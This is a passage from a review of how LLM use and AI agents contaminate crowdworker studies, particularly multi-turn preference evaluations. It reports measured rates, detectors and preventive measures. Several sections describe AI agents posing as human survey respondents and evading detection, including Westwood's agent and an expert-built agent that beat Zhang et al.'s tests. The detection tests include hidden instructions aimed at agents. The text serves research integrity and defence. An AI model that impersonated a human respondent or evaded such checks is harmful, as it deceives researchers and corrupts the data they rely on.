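*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) ranks text-rich tasks as the most vulnerable to AI use and supervised or identity-vetted settings as less vulnerable. A multi-turn preference study is hard to place in this ranking. Workers have to write messages and sometimes reasons for their choices, though usually less text than a 100-word summary. They need only click to record a judgement, but judging honestly may require more reading than a medical abstract does.

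### What workers' ChatGPT histories show

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI assistance in all the work a group of Prolific workers did over more than three years. They used the workers' ChatGPT conversations, so they did not have to infer assistance from the style of the answers.

The workers had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study. The researchers invited 767 of them to upload their Prolific records, and 425 did. Of these, 408 had usable records, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies from December 2022 to February 2026. All had said they used ChatGPT at least once a week.

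For each submission, the researchers looked for ChatGPT messages the worker sent between starting and finishing the study. They excluded submissions that took more than two hours because many were probably abandoned sessions. They found at least one message during 12,564 submissions (1.76%). They then used an LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge from these exchanges whether ChatGPT had supplied, or materially added to, an answer the worker was supposed to give. Help with instructions did not count, nor did polishing an answer whose substance came from the worker.

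By this definition, ChatGPT had assisted with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate showed no detectable trend over the period, even though chatbots improved greatly.

Most of the assisted submissions came from a few workers. The top 21, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64.1% of them, and the top 10% accounted for 78.2%. Without those 21 workers, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. The published figures imply that these 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their own submissions.

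### Why 68% of workers and 1% of submissions are both true

The same records show that 68.4% of the 408 workers, or about 279, had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. This figure is much higher than the 1% rate because it is a share of workers, not submissions, and the workers made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who used ChatGPT on one submission in a thousand, at random, would have an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. Excluding the 21 heaviest users, the other 258 workers who had used it had about ten assisted submissions each, typically out of hundreds or thousands. Only 13.5% of all the workers had assistance on 2% or more of their submissions.

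For a preference study that accepts one submission per worker, the relevant figure is the 1%. The expected number of assisted submissions from 1,000 workers like these is about ten, not 684. The actual number could vary a good deal with how many heavy users take part.

"Ever used" figures also depend heavily on the length of the record and on classification errors. One misclassified exchange in three years is enough for an honest worker to be counted as a user, but it barely changes the share of submissions counted as LLM-assisted.

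Surveys usually ask workers whether they have ever used AI, so they also produce high numbers. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes.

They also asked 1,996 other workers indirectly, so that none had to admit to using AI. Each read two lists of statements, including one about having recently abandoned a Prolific study partway through, and reported only how many statements in each list were true of them. One list, chosen at random, also included the statement about using AI. If a list's average count rises by 0.14 when it includes that statement, about 14% of workers have used AI. The estimate was 14.2%, which did not differ significantly from the share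 who reported using AI when asked directly.

Anonymity therefore made little difference, but both figures are far below 68.4%, partly because the survey included people who seldom use ChatGPT. Yet 63% of the survey sample used it weekly, so even if everyone who admitted use were a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be only about 23%. The workers who donated their histories may also have been more experienced, and many people probably forget having asked a chatbot one question two years ago.

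### Help with choices as well as text

The most important finding for preference studies is that ChatGPT supplied bounded responses in 52.6% of assisted submissions and free text in 57.5%. Some workers got help with both. A bounded response is an answer picked from fixed options, such as a choice or a rating, though Sehgal and colleagues also count exact answers such as a number or a date.

Workers used ChatGPT for subjective questions as well as factual ones. In 55.1% of assisted submissions, it supplied an answer about the worker's own experience, attitudes or preferences, or an evaluation of something. In 52.2% it helped with knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, and in 11.9% with creative writing.

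Pairwise judgements fall into the categories "bounded" and "evaluation", but the study does not give a separate rate for them. The 52.6% is a share of assisted submissions, not the chance that a worker gets help with a bounded question. Workers had assistance with bounded responses in about 0.5% of all submissions. Most online studies probably contain at least one bounded question, so the rate among those studies is probably only a little higher.

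Workers seem to consult ChatGPT about particular questions rather than hand over whole studies. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the time from the first ChatGPT message to the last covered a median of 29% of the session. But in a preference study with one judgement at the end, a single exchange is enough to replace the whole result.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions that they either approved or rejected, almost the same as the 99.7% for unassisted ones. For bounded responses the figure was 99.7%. Some exchanges included the study's instructions. In 60 cases with a payment decision, those instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and all 60 workers were paid. Approval on Prolific can be automatic, so researchers may not have knowingly accepted these answers. Still, a worker who consults ChatGPT has very little reason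 to expect a penalty, and researchers cannot treat approval as evidence of unaided work.

The odds of assistance were also higher among workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life, roughly doubling with each standard deviation of daily use. They were higher for better-paid submissions and for longer ones too. A multi-turn conversation takes longer than a quick questionnaire, so its rate of assistance may be above average. However, consulting a chatbot could itself make a session longer.

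### How far the 1% can be trusted

The largest gap in the evidence is workers' use of other chatbots. Of the 408 workers, 312 (76.5%) used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations. If those services helped with as many submissions as ChatGPT did, and with different ones, the true rate would be about 2%. But the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who made up 63% of the surveyed workers. If nobody else on Prolific used ChatGPT for studies, its rate across the platform would be nearer 0.6%. Sehgal and colleagues say they cannot tell which bias is larger.

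The classifier made mistakes, but probably not enough to change the result much. The lead author checked 100 submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT messages and agreed with the classifier on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.76. Even if that error rate held throughout and every mistake were in the same direction, the result would still be between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. A timestamp and a chat log also cannot prove that a worker used the advice, since the worker might have asked ChatGPT which option to choose and then picked another.

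Selection bias is harder to assess. People who uploaded their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. Workers had also donated their ChatGPT histories months before the request for Prolific records, so they had little opportunity to hide relevant conversations. But only 767 of the 2,884 people eligible for the earlier study completed it and donated their histories. People who regularly used ChatGPT to answer studies might have been less willing to donate, and the comparison within the 767 cannot rule this out.

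The result also covers only Prolific. Xu and Malkin found LLM use to be about ten times as common on MTurk, so researchers running a study there should not assume 1%.

The rates from the summarising task and the ChatGPT histories are compatible, as Sehgal and colleagues point out. A third of workers can use an LLM on a task well suited to it while using one on very few of their other submissions. The rate in a preference study must fall somewhere in this range, but no one appears to have directly measured LLM assistance in multi-turn preference studies. HUMAINE's effort checks did not produce a rate of LLM use.

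It is hard to tell from ordinary exclusion figures how many workers used a language model. *Watching AI Think* (2026) recruited 247 Prolific workers to talk to a chatbot and excluded 13 (5.3%) for not doing the task properly or for entering text implausibly fast. Pasting from another chatbot would be that fast, but so would pasting from a web page, and the 13 also include people who went off task.

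On Prolific, about 1% is a reasonable starting assumption for the rate at which chatbots choose the winner, though the estimate is more uncertain than the published interval suggests. The rate for messages and written reasons could be several times higher if the study requires a lot of text. Researchers reporting a preference study would do better to measure these rates themselves than to rely on these estimates.

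### AI agents

An AI agent could write the messages, choose the winner and supply the reason with no person involved. Researchers have mostly looked for agents in surveys, and two large comparisons of platforms in 2026 reported very different rates.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Their detector flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and employs Gordon and another of the seven authors. A third used to advise the company, and the other four are academics who said that Prolific did not pay them.

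Prolific also developed the detector, which looks for signs that software is operating the browser. Gordon (2026) describes the company's test of it in *Authenticity checks*. Five agents each took a survey 25 times. They included versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and one agent that Prolific had built to avoid detection. 125 Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings also took the survey. The detector caught every agent and flagged none of the people.

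That is a good result, but 125 correct answers do not prove a zero error rate. A check that wrongly flagged 2.4% of people would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 125. The platform results set a tighter limit, because a detector that flags no more than 1% of everyone cannot be wrongly flagging many honest people.

Missed agents are a greater concern. The 125 agent runs came from only five agents, and runs of the same agent probably resemble each other, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of agents. Gordon and colleagues argue against a large hidden population of agents. The responses they flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those from the simple scripted bots that predate LLMs. When they ran real LLM agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure. This is good evidence that most of the flagged responses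 came from older bots, but it can't show that the unflagged ones came from people, since an agent the detector missed would look like an excellent respondent.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person, so they could be sure these respondents were human, and to several commercial AI agents. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of the people but more than 40% of the agents failed. The strongest test was based on how respondents typed. The others checked for knowledge few people have, obedience to instructions hidden from human readers, and use of an automated browser.

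Respondents who failed any of the five checks counted as potential AI. All the commercial agents with ordinary instructions failed, as did 2.4% of the people tested in person. Failure rates on the seven online platforms ranged from 6% to 41%.

| Sample | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
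| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The failures affected the survey's results. At the end, respondents rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding respondents who had failed a test lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. MTurk has since announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

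### Why the two comparisons disagree

A failed test is not the same thing as an agent. If a test catches a share s of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people, then the share of agents in a sample is

(share flagged − f) / (s − f)

For Prolific, taking f as 2.4% and s as 100%, this gives (6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or 3.7%. But the estimate depends heavily on f. The people tested in person had research assistants nearby, whereas someone at home can look up an answer or paste text from another window, which could make a human fail the tests. If 6% of human workers at home fail, the estimated share of agents falls to zero. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was also not statistically significant.

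Combining five tests catches more agents but also produces more false alarms. On the typing test alone, only three of the 200 Prolific respondents (1.5%) failed. This is close to the rate of at most 1% that Gordon and colleagues found, so the two studies barely conflict on Prolific.

False alarms would have to be much more common to explain the rates elsewhere. They would have to occur at eight times the in-person rate to account for the 19.6% on the Qualtrics panel. This is possible if many people there paste their answers, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often false alarms occur among unsupervised people.

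The reported range also depends on which platforms are included. Without MTurk, the top of the range in Zhang and colleagues' study falls from 41% to 19.6%. Recruitment within a platform matters too. Gordon told Retraction Watch that their study used respondents with high approval ratings, a filter that probably removes some scripted bots as well as careless people.

Both studies included MTurk, however, and the rates there still differed, at 11–16% and 41%. The most plausible explanation is that the detectors measure different things. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer may fail a typing test while using a normal browser. Xu and Malkin flagged most of their MTurk respondents for LLM use, which is consistent with this explanation, although 40.8% of those respondents came from closely related IP addresses and may not have been answering independently. Zhang and colleagues caution that their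 tests may miss people who use an LLM to improve their own answers. Their 41% is therefore not a count of agents alone or a complete count of LLM assistance.

### The dispute over Westwood's agent

Much of this research responds to a 2025 paper by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who built an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and passed the checks meant to detect it. Westwood called LLMs a potential existential threat to online survey research. Researchers disagree about what his findings imply.

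Westwood's supporters argue that once an agent can pass as a person, researchers can no longer assume that their respondents are people. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, go further and suggest that agents may already be taking part in reaction-time experiments. Among 39 Prolific participants, they found several whose reaction times looked more like computer-generated numbers than human ones. This evidence is weak because they compared the participants with numbers drawn from a simple bell curve, not with recordings of actual agents. They also had no independent evidence that the suspects were not people, and the suspicious signs did not all appear in the same individuals.

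Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood and those who followed treat three different problems as one. In the first, a person uses an LLM to help with answers. In the second, a person gives an agent a link to a single survey. In the third, an agent operates on a platform by itself, with its own account and a credible history, and completes study after study undetected. In their view, Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey from a link. Platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and look for odd patterns across studies, and Westwood did not test an agent against those defences.

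This is a fair criticism of any estimate that infers how common agents are from what they can do. It is less reassuring about workers who already have a genuine account, because they can pass the identity check in person and then hand a study to an agent. An agent would most easily enter a preference study this way. Rothschild and colleagues' point about patterns across studies still applies, but a worker who did this only occasionally would leave few such patterns.

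Each side also says it cannot check the other's evidence. Rothschild and colleagues say that Westwood withheld the agent's code. They also say that a follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which reported AI use among real respondents, did not include the survey or the analysis. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the study by Gordon and colleagues because Prolific has not given outside researchers access to its detector. Westwood had declined an invitation to collaborate on that study and pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome.

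Prolific has a considerable stake in this question. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that outside MTurk the threat from AI agents is for now "more hypothetical than empirical". The same letter advertises a guarantee that Prolific will refund twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. Gordon and Rothschild, two of the five people who signed the reply to Westwood, have worked for or advised Prolific, as they disclose. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

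The critics may still be right, and there is a precedent for their caution. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2022 paper that attributed 97% of its questionnaire responses to bots. Later researchers disputed this and concluded that most poor responses came from people. Gordon and colleagues likewise found that differences between platform types in the quality of human answers had an effect several times larger than that of agents or LLM assistance. Researchers who attribute every strange answer to AI may therefore overlook workers who did not read the replies.

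In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), Westwood says that the technology to verify human participation exists and that researchers and companies need the will to use it. Westwood does not argue for abandoning online research.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful independent evidence, because they published their data and tested their methods on verified people. They invited outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests detected all six agents whose designers did not know the survey's contents, but never detected a seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them. However, that agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

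At those prices, nobody would use such an agent to earn money. HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour comes to about £2.25 for a typical session, which would not cover the cost either. That could change as models become cheaper, and the cost would not deter someone who wants to influence a ranking and doesn't mind paying. Gordon, whose study found so few agents, told Retraction Watch that the field was changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead.

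## Recruitment, pay, instructions and barriers to copying

Researchers can prevent some bad judgements through their choice of workers, pay, instructions and restrictions on copying text. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from surveys and writing tasks, so it applies more directly to the messages and reasons that workers type in a preference study than to the model they pick.

### Choosing a platform and its workers

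A strict approval filter does not guarantee a sample free of LLM-assisted responses. Every worker in Xu and Malkin's five-minute survey about drones had an approval rating above 98%, yet the researchers flagged 83.7% of those on MTurk for LLM use, compared with 8% of those on Prolific.

Approval filters work better against random clicking than against LLM use. CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants for online studies, cites a 2014 finding that MTurk workers with low ratings were much more likely to give random answers. But Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers on Prolific approve nearly all LLM-assisted submissions, so a worker who used ChatGPT in every study could still easily pass a filter that requires a 98% approval rate.

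Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that MTurk's critics sometimes misunderstand how to use it, and that researchers are responsible for the quality of their own data. Xu and Malkin's result suggests that by 2025 careful filtering was not enough on MTurk. The question is now mostly historical because Amazon has decided to close the platform (TechRadar, *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*).

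Another option is a platform that vets people before they can take part. According to Prolific's *Setting standards for authentic human data collection*, the company invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and those invited must then pass more than 110 checks. Prolific also carries out surprise video checks, which workers have an hour to complete. The video checks should catch someone who has bought or stolen an account, but not a genuine worker who hands a study to an AI agent.

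Researchers could also exclude frequent chatbot users. In a 2023 experiment by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and their co-authors, workers who often used tools like ChatGPT were 18.7% more likely to use one for the task. But excluding them from a preference study would remove many of the people whose opinions of chatbots matter most.

### Pay, session length and caps

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 ($8) an hour and recommends £9 ($12). According to its *Underpaying studies* page, it calculates a study's hourly rate from the median time workers take, so a researcher can't meet the minimum by underestimating how long the reading will take.

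Some evidence suggests that better pay helps. Prolific's payment guidance cites a 2023 experiment in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. The guidance also cites research suggesting that studies paying too little attract a narrower group of people. That research puts the practical minimum at about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for 30-minute ones, because most people expect a higher hourly rate for longer work. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, close to the minimum for shorter studies. A 52-minute session like PRISM-X's would presumably need a higher rate.

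Fair pay encourages people to take part, but a higher fixed fee also rewards rushing, so researchers need another way to get workers to read the responses. A worker who finished HUMAINE's 15-minute session in five minutes would have earned £27 an hour. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT assistance was more common in better-paid submissions, although this does not show that the pay caused it.

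Shortening the session is an obvious way to reduce fatigue. Xu and Malkin tested the effect of length by comparing their survey with a ten-minute version that had eight more multiple-choice questions and three more open-ended ones, at the same rate of $15 an hour. They flagged one of 50 workers (2%) in the longer version and four of 50 (8%) in the shorter one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Sehgal and colleagues' much larger dataset suggests the opposite pattern. Ten minutes is also short for a multi-turn study. Xu and Malkin still suspect that a very long survey with many compulsory written answers would tempt even well-meaning people to use an LLM.

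A cap on judgements per worker limits how much one person can distort the results. Suppose a study collects 1,000 judgements, and 60% of the honest ones favour model A. One worker supplies 200 of the 1,000 and always picks the longer reply, which is always B's. A's win rate falls to 48%, and B appears to be better. With a cap of ten, the same worker could lower A's win rate only to 59.4%. Caps are especially useful when workers could otherwise do as many tasks as they like, because those who skip the reading can complete the most. However, the researcher has to recruit and train more people, and learns less about each one.

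### Bonuses for careful judging

Workers on a fixed fee earn the same for a careful judgement as for a random click. Researchers can add a bonus for care, but they need a way to measure care when there are no correct answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose showing workers some pairs twice and paying them according to how often they make the same choice both times.

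Their model assumes that a worker judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Even careful workers sometimes change their minds about a close call, and the model represents this with δ, which is 0 for someone who never does. The chance that a worker's two answers match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.2, a worker who is always careful will match 90% of the time, one who is careful half the time will match 70%, and one who always guesses will match 50%.

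Companies more often have an expert check a sample of each worker's judgements, but this works badly when tastes differ. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first reply in a pair, and the expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it. A careful worker will agree with the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a worker who flips a coin. In three of the four preference datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 judgements per worker to tell careful workers from careless ones with reasonable confidence. Few crowdworkers judge that many pairs in one study.

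The researchers compare two payment schemes. In a *binary contract*, workers get a base fee plus a fixed bonus if they reach a set number of matches. In a *linear contract*, pay rises steadily with the share of matches.

Suppose a study repeats ten pairs and pays a bonus to workers who give the same answer both times on at least eight of them. Someone who matches 90% of the time has a 93% chance of earning the bonus, and someone who flips a coin has a 5% chance. But an honest worker who finds the choices harder and matches 80% of the time will miss it about a third of the time. Under a linear contract, which pays a fixed amount per match, that worker would lose only a little money for each mismatch.

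The model assumes that workers dislike this kind of risk, so a company has to pay them extra to accept it. More repeated pairs make the measurement less noisy and reduce this extra pay. With n repeated pairs, the company's loss from being unable to observe care directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a binary one. Once n is large, quadrupling it cuts the loss to a quarter under the linear contract and to a little under half under the binary one. No contract in the model reduces the loss at a faster rate than the linear one.

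These results come from mathematics and numerical examples, not from an experiment with paid workers. The model assumes that all careless workers choose at random, which leaves out the people who could exploit the scheme most easily. A worker who always picks the longer reply, or who has a chatbot choose, will give the same answer to a repeated pair nearly every time and collect almost the full bonus. Swapping the sides of the repeated pair would expose someone who always clicks left, but not either of these workers. Nobody can have the same live conversation twice, so a multi-turn study would have to use finished transcripts for the repeats.

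Researchers can also base a bonus on *gold pairs*, comparisons in which the better answer is already known. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes choosing pairs for which the preference is highly certain. It cites earlier evidence that such bonuses make workers more accurate and that workers can defeat the checks by colluding. A bonus for accuracy may also give workers a new reason to ask a chatbot, to be sure of choosing the expected answer.

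On Prolific, the base fee must meet the minimum hourly rate without counting any bonus. Researchers can therefore use either contract only for pay above that minimum.

### Asking workers not to use LLMs

Veselovsky and Ribeiro's team ran the main experiment on prevention, using the same medical summarising task as in their earlier estimates. In July 2023 they randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine conditions, each combining one of three instructions with one of three barriers.

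In the basic instruction, the researchers said they expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. In an indirect request, they asked workers to do their best to summarise the abstract "in your own words". In a direct request, they told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said they would be monitoring this. Workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

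The table shows the percentage of LLM use that the researchers' classifier estimated in each condition.

| Instruction | No barrier | Text as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either barrier reduced the estimate from 27.6% to about 16%, a fall of about 40%, though the researchers describe it as about half. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered LLM use by about six percentage points, the image by eight and the block on copying by seven. The indirect request lowered it by only two points, which was not statistically significant. With about 80 workers in each condition and margins of error of four to seven points, small differences between individual cells mean little.

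The barriers may have worked by making LLMs less convenient. Across the whole experiment, workers who admitted using an LLM finished in 21.9% less time than the others. Among workers who faced a barrier, those who admitted using an LLM were not significantly faster.

As a measure of quality, the researchers counted how many of the abstract's essential keywords each summary kept. Summaries that the classifier labelled as synthetic kept 40.1% of them, against 31.2% for those labelled as human, so successful prevention removes some of the better summaries. The direct request also lowered keyword retention by 5.8%, with similar results among only the summaries labelled as human. The researchers suggest that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

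In a preference study, the same reluctance might produce shorter messages or vaguer reasons. This is usually acceptable, because researchers need to know what the worker wanted to ask and which answer they liked. The synthetic summaries were also much more alike than the human ones, and a preference study would lose some of the variety in people's preferences if workers had a chatbot write for them.

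Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* recommends telling workers not to use AI and explaining why. It cites this experiment as evidence that explicit, reasoned instructions reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Those figures come from a stricter measure, which counted only workers who finished implausibly fast or pasted text with traces of ChatGPT's interface, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Giving a reason is still sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because the direct request warned of monitoring without explaining why AI was a problem. The same page attributes the near-halving of LLM use to combining images with blocked copying, but no worker in the experiment faced both barriers.

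Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers to agree to complete the survey without AI, explaining that it needed the real opinions of real people. They flagged none of these workers, compared with four of 50 in the ordinary version. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, even before correcting for the number of tests they ran. Finding no cases among 50 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

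Warning workers that AI-assisted answers will be rejected may work better than asking them not to use AI. In *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?*, Jaffe describes how CloudResearch compared three groups on its own platform, Connect. One group read nothing about AI, another read an instruction not to use it, and the third read a warning that researchers would reject AI-assisted answers. AI use was lowest in the third group, at one person in 100. Jaffe acknowledges that the detection methods were not foolproof, and the company has an interest in showing that its participants follow instructions.

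The request had a clearer effect on the AI agents that Xu and Malkin tested in February 2026. Without it, Claude completed the survey in 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity in 21. With it, Claude completed none and Perplexity seven, each time selecting the option for people who could not guarantee that they would avoid AI. Gemini refused to do the survey with or without the request. These were ordinary commercial products, and an agent built to deceive researchers would probably ignore the request.

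A rule against AI use needs more precise wording in a preference study than in a survey, because workers have to use two LLMs to take part. "Do not use AI tools" could confuse honest workers, and less honest ones could read it as allowing them to ask Model A for the next question. A better instruction would tell workers not to ask any AI, including the two models on the screen, what to write or which model is better. Prolific recommends repeating the rule before important written answers, and repeating it beside the buttons for choosing a winner would make equal sense.

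Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders about AI can make participants self-conscious, or suspicious that others are using it. This is probably a smaller problem in studies where participants know they are talking to an AI and don't interact with each other.

### Blocking copying and pasting

Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 workers on MTurk, but still suspected at least 27.5% of them of using an LLM. They also found that 29.4% gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7% of these 51 workers but for none in the other conditions, which suggests that the workers with missing data had altered or disabled the code that blocked pasting.

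The 27.5% is not directly comparable with the 83.7% from the ordinary MTurk survey, because most of the evidence for the higher figure came from pasting. Blocking probably reduced LLM use, but some workers who would otherwise have pasted a chatbot's answer may have typed a useless answer instead.

Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying enabled, though they think a block might work better on other platforms. Veselovsky and Ribeiro point out that a block can prevent researchers from using pasting as a clue to LLM use. Rilla and colleagues avoided this problem in a study on Prolific by blocking pasting but recording every attempt. In that study, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, compared with 45% in the earlier pilot. The researchers had added several bot checks at the same time, so the block may not explain the whole drop. A few people who passed all the checks still gave identical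 nonsensical answers.

Blocking copy and paste is likely to protect a worker's messages better than their choice. A worker who wants a chatbot to write a 100-word summary has to give it the abstract and transfer the 100 words back to the study page. For a choice, they can take a screenshot of both conversations, read "B" in the chatbot's reply and click. Showing text as an image doesn't prevent this, since chatbots can now read images. It would also be awkward to implement in a live chat and would exclude workers who use screen readers.

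Blocking pasting can also distort the conversations. People often paste text into chatbots to improve a draft email or understand an error message. If a study prevents this, workers will tend to ask shorter, more general questions, and the win rate may not reflect how well the models help with real documents. Blocking pasting only in the box where workers write their reasons would avoid this problem.

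Agents vary in how they enter text. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting, Perplexity completed none of its 30 attempts because it relied on pasting, while Claude's agent, which simulated typing, completed 18.

Stronger barriers exist, but they are intrusive. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, and Rilla and colleagues suggest supervised video calls. Researchers might use either with a small group to estimate how much LLM use goes undetected in the ordinary study, but few could afford to supervise thousands of workers.

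### What help to allow

Some workers use AI for harmless reasons. Rilla and colleagues mention people who use an LLM to translate the instructions. Gaskell reports in *AI in Surveys* that the most common reason for using AI in a survey of about 800 Prolific users was needing help to express their thoughts. Many of those who avoided it thought using it would be cheating.

Researchers disagree about how to treat writing tools. Xu and Malkin asked survey participants not to use ChatGPT or the writing tool Grammarly. Veselovsky and Ribeiro ask whether text written with a spellchecker should count as synthetic, and caution against equating LLM use with cheating.

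In a preference study, the sensible test of outside help is whether it changes what the worker asks or which model they prefer. Correcting a message's spelling changes neither, and translating it usually doesn't either, provided that the worker can read the replies well enough to judge them. Asking a chatbot which reply is better replaces the judgement the researcher is paying for.

Fact-checking is harder to classify. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected preference data to train AI models, found that people judged pairs better with LLM tools than without them, particularly on objective tasks. Researchers may therefore want to allow such tools if they are studying which answer is correct, but not if they are studying which answer people prefer, because ordinary users often don't check facts. Either choice can be reasonable if every worker gets the same rule.

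The rule on using LLMs and other tools also has to be explicit. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, Prolific tells participants not to use LLMs unless a study permits it. If researchers accept translation tools but don't mention them, conscientious workers may struggle without them while others use them.

### When withholding pay is justified

Under Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?*, researchers who suspect AI use may consider excluding the response from their analysis, but they need clear evidence that the worker broke the study's terms to reject it and withhold pay.

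Even an accurate detector may not provide that evidence. Prolific has its own check for LLM use in written answers and reports that 98.7% of its flags were correct in testing. Prolific's *Methodological justification pack* adds that the check catches about four in five AI-assisted responses and classifies 88.4% of all responses correctly. If half the test responses were AI-assisted, the check wrongly flags about 1% of honest answers. Suppose 1,000 workers each write one answer and ten of them use an LLM. The check would flag about eight of those ten and about ten honest workers, so more than half the flagged workers would be honest. Prolific allows researchers to reject the responses it flags most confidently after a brief manual review, but that review needs to be thorough when LLM use is rare.

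Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) describes wrongly withholding pay from a real participant as an ethical harm. Under the guidance, researchers must follow any payment conditions in the consent form, and may have to pay everyone if the form contained none. Researchers who want the option of refusing payment therefore have to state the conditions before anyone starts work.

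CloudResearch points out that when researchers approve bad work, the people who did it keep their good ratings and go on to other studies, which is partly why approval filters fail to catch LLM users. This is an argument for rejecting more people, but a single mistaken rejection can cost an honest worker future income as well as the fee. Xu and Malkin would prefer platforms to make it easier to report suspected LLM use, with safeguards against abuse. They paid all their participants, whether or not they suspected them of using LLMs.

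Researchers can most easily justify withholding pay when a worker has agreed to a clear rule and left direct evidence of breaking it, such as a written reason for their choice that contains text from a chatbot's interface. Without such evidence, researchers should normally pay a worker who has held the required conversation and chosen a winner, even if a rule set in advance excludes that worker's judgement from the win rate.

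## Checks that catch careless judging

Most studies detect careless judgements with some mixture of test comparisons, timing records and written answers. Each check misses some careless workers and wrongly flags some careful ones, so the threshold matters as much as the choice of check.

### How many gold pairs a guesser can pass

To check for attention, the researcher mixes a few gold pairs in with the ordinary ones, without marking them, and counts how often each worker picks the better reply. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance each time, so the chance of passing k independent gold pairs is

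(1/2)^k

A worker who guesses at random has a 25% chance of getting both of two check pairs right, and about a 3% chance of getting all five right if there are five. But careful workers also make mistakes, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong button. If a careful worker is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in five pairs is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

Allowing a mistake helps a great deal, as the table shows.

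| Rule for passing | Guessers who pass | Careful workers who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct out of two | 25% | 10% |
| Five out of five | 3% | 23% |
| At least four out of five | 19% | 2% |
| At least eight out of ten | 5% | 1% |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers guess and the rest are careful. Requiring five correct answers out of five removes about 48 guessers and 215 careful workers. Requiring four out of five removes about 41 guessers and 21 careful workers. The stricter rule removes about eight more guessers but also nearly 200 more careful workers.

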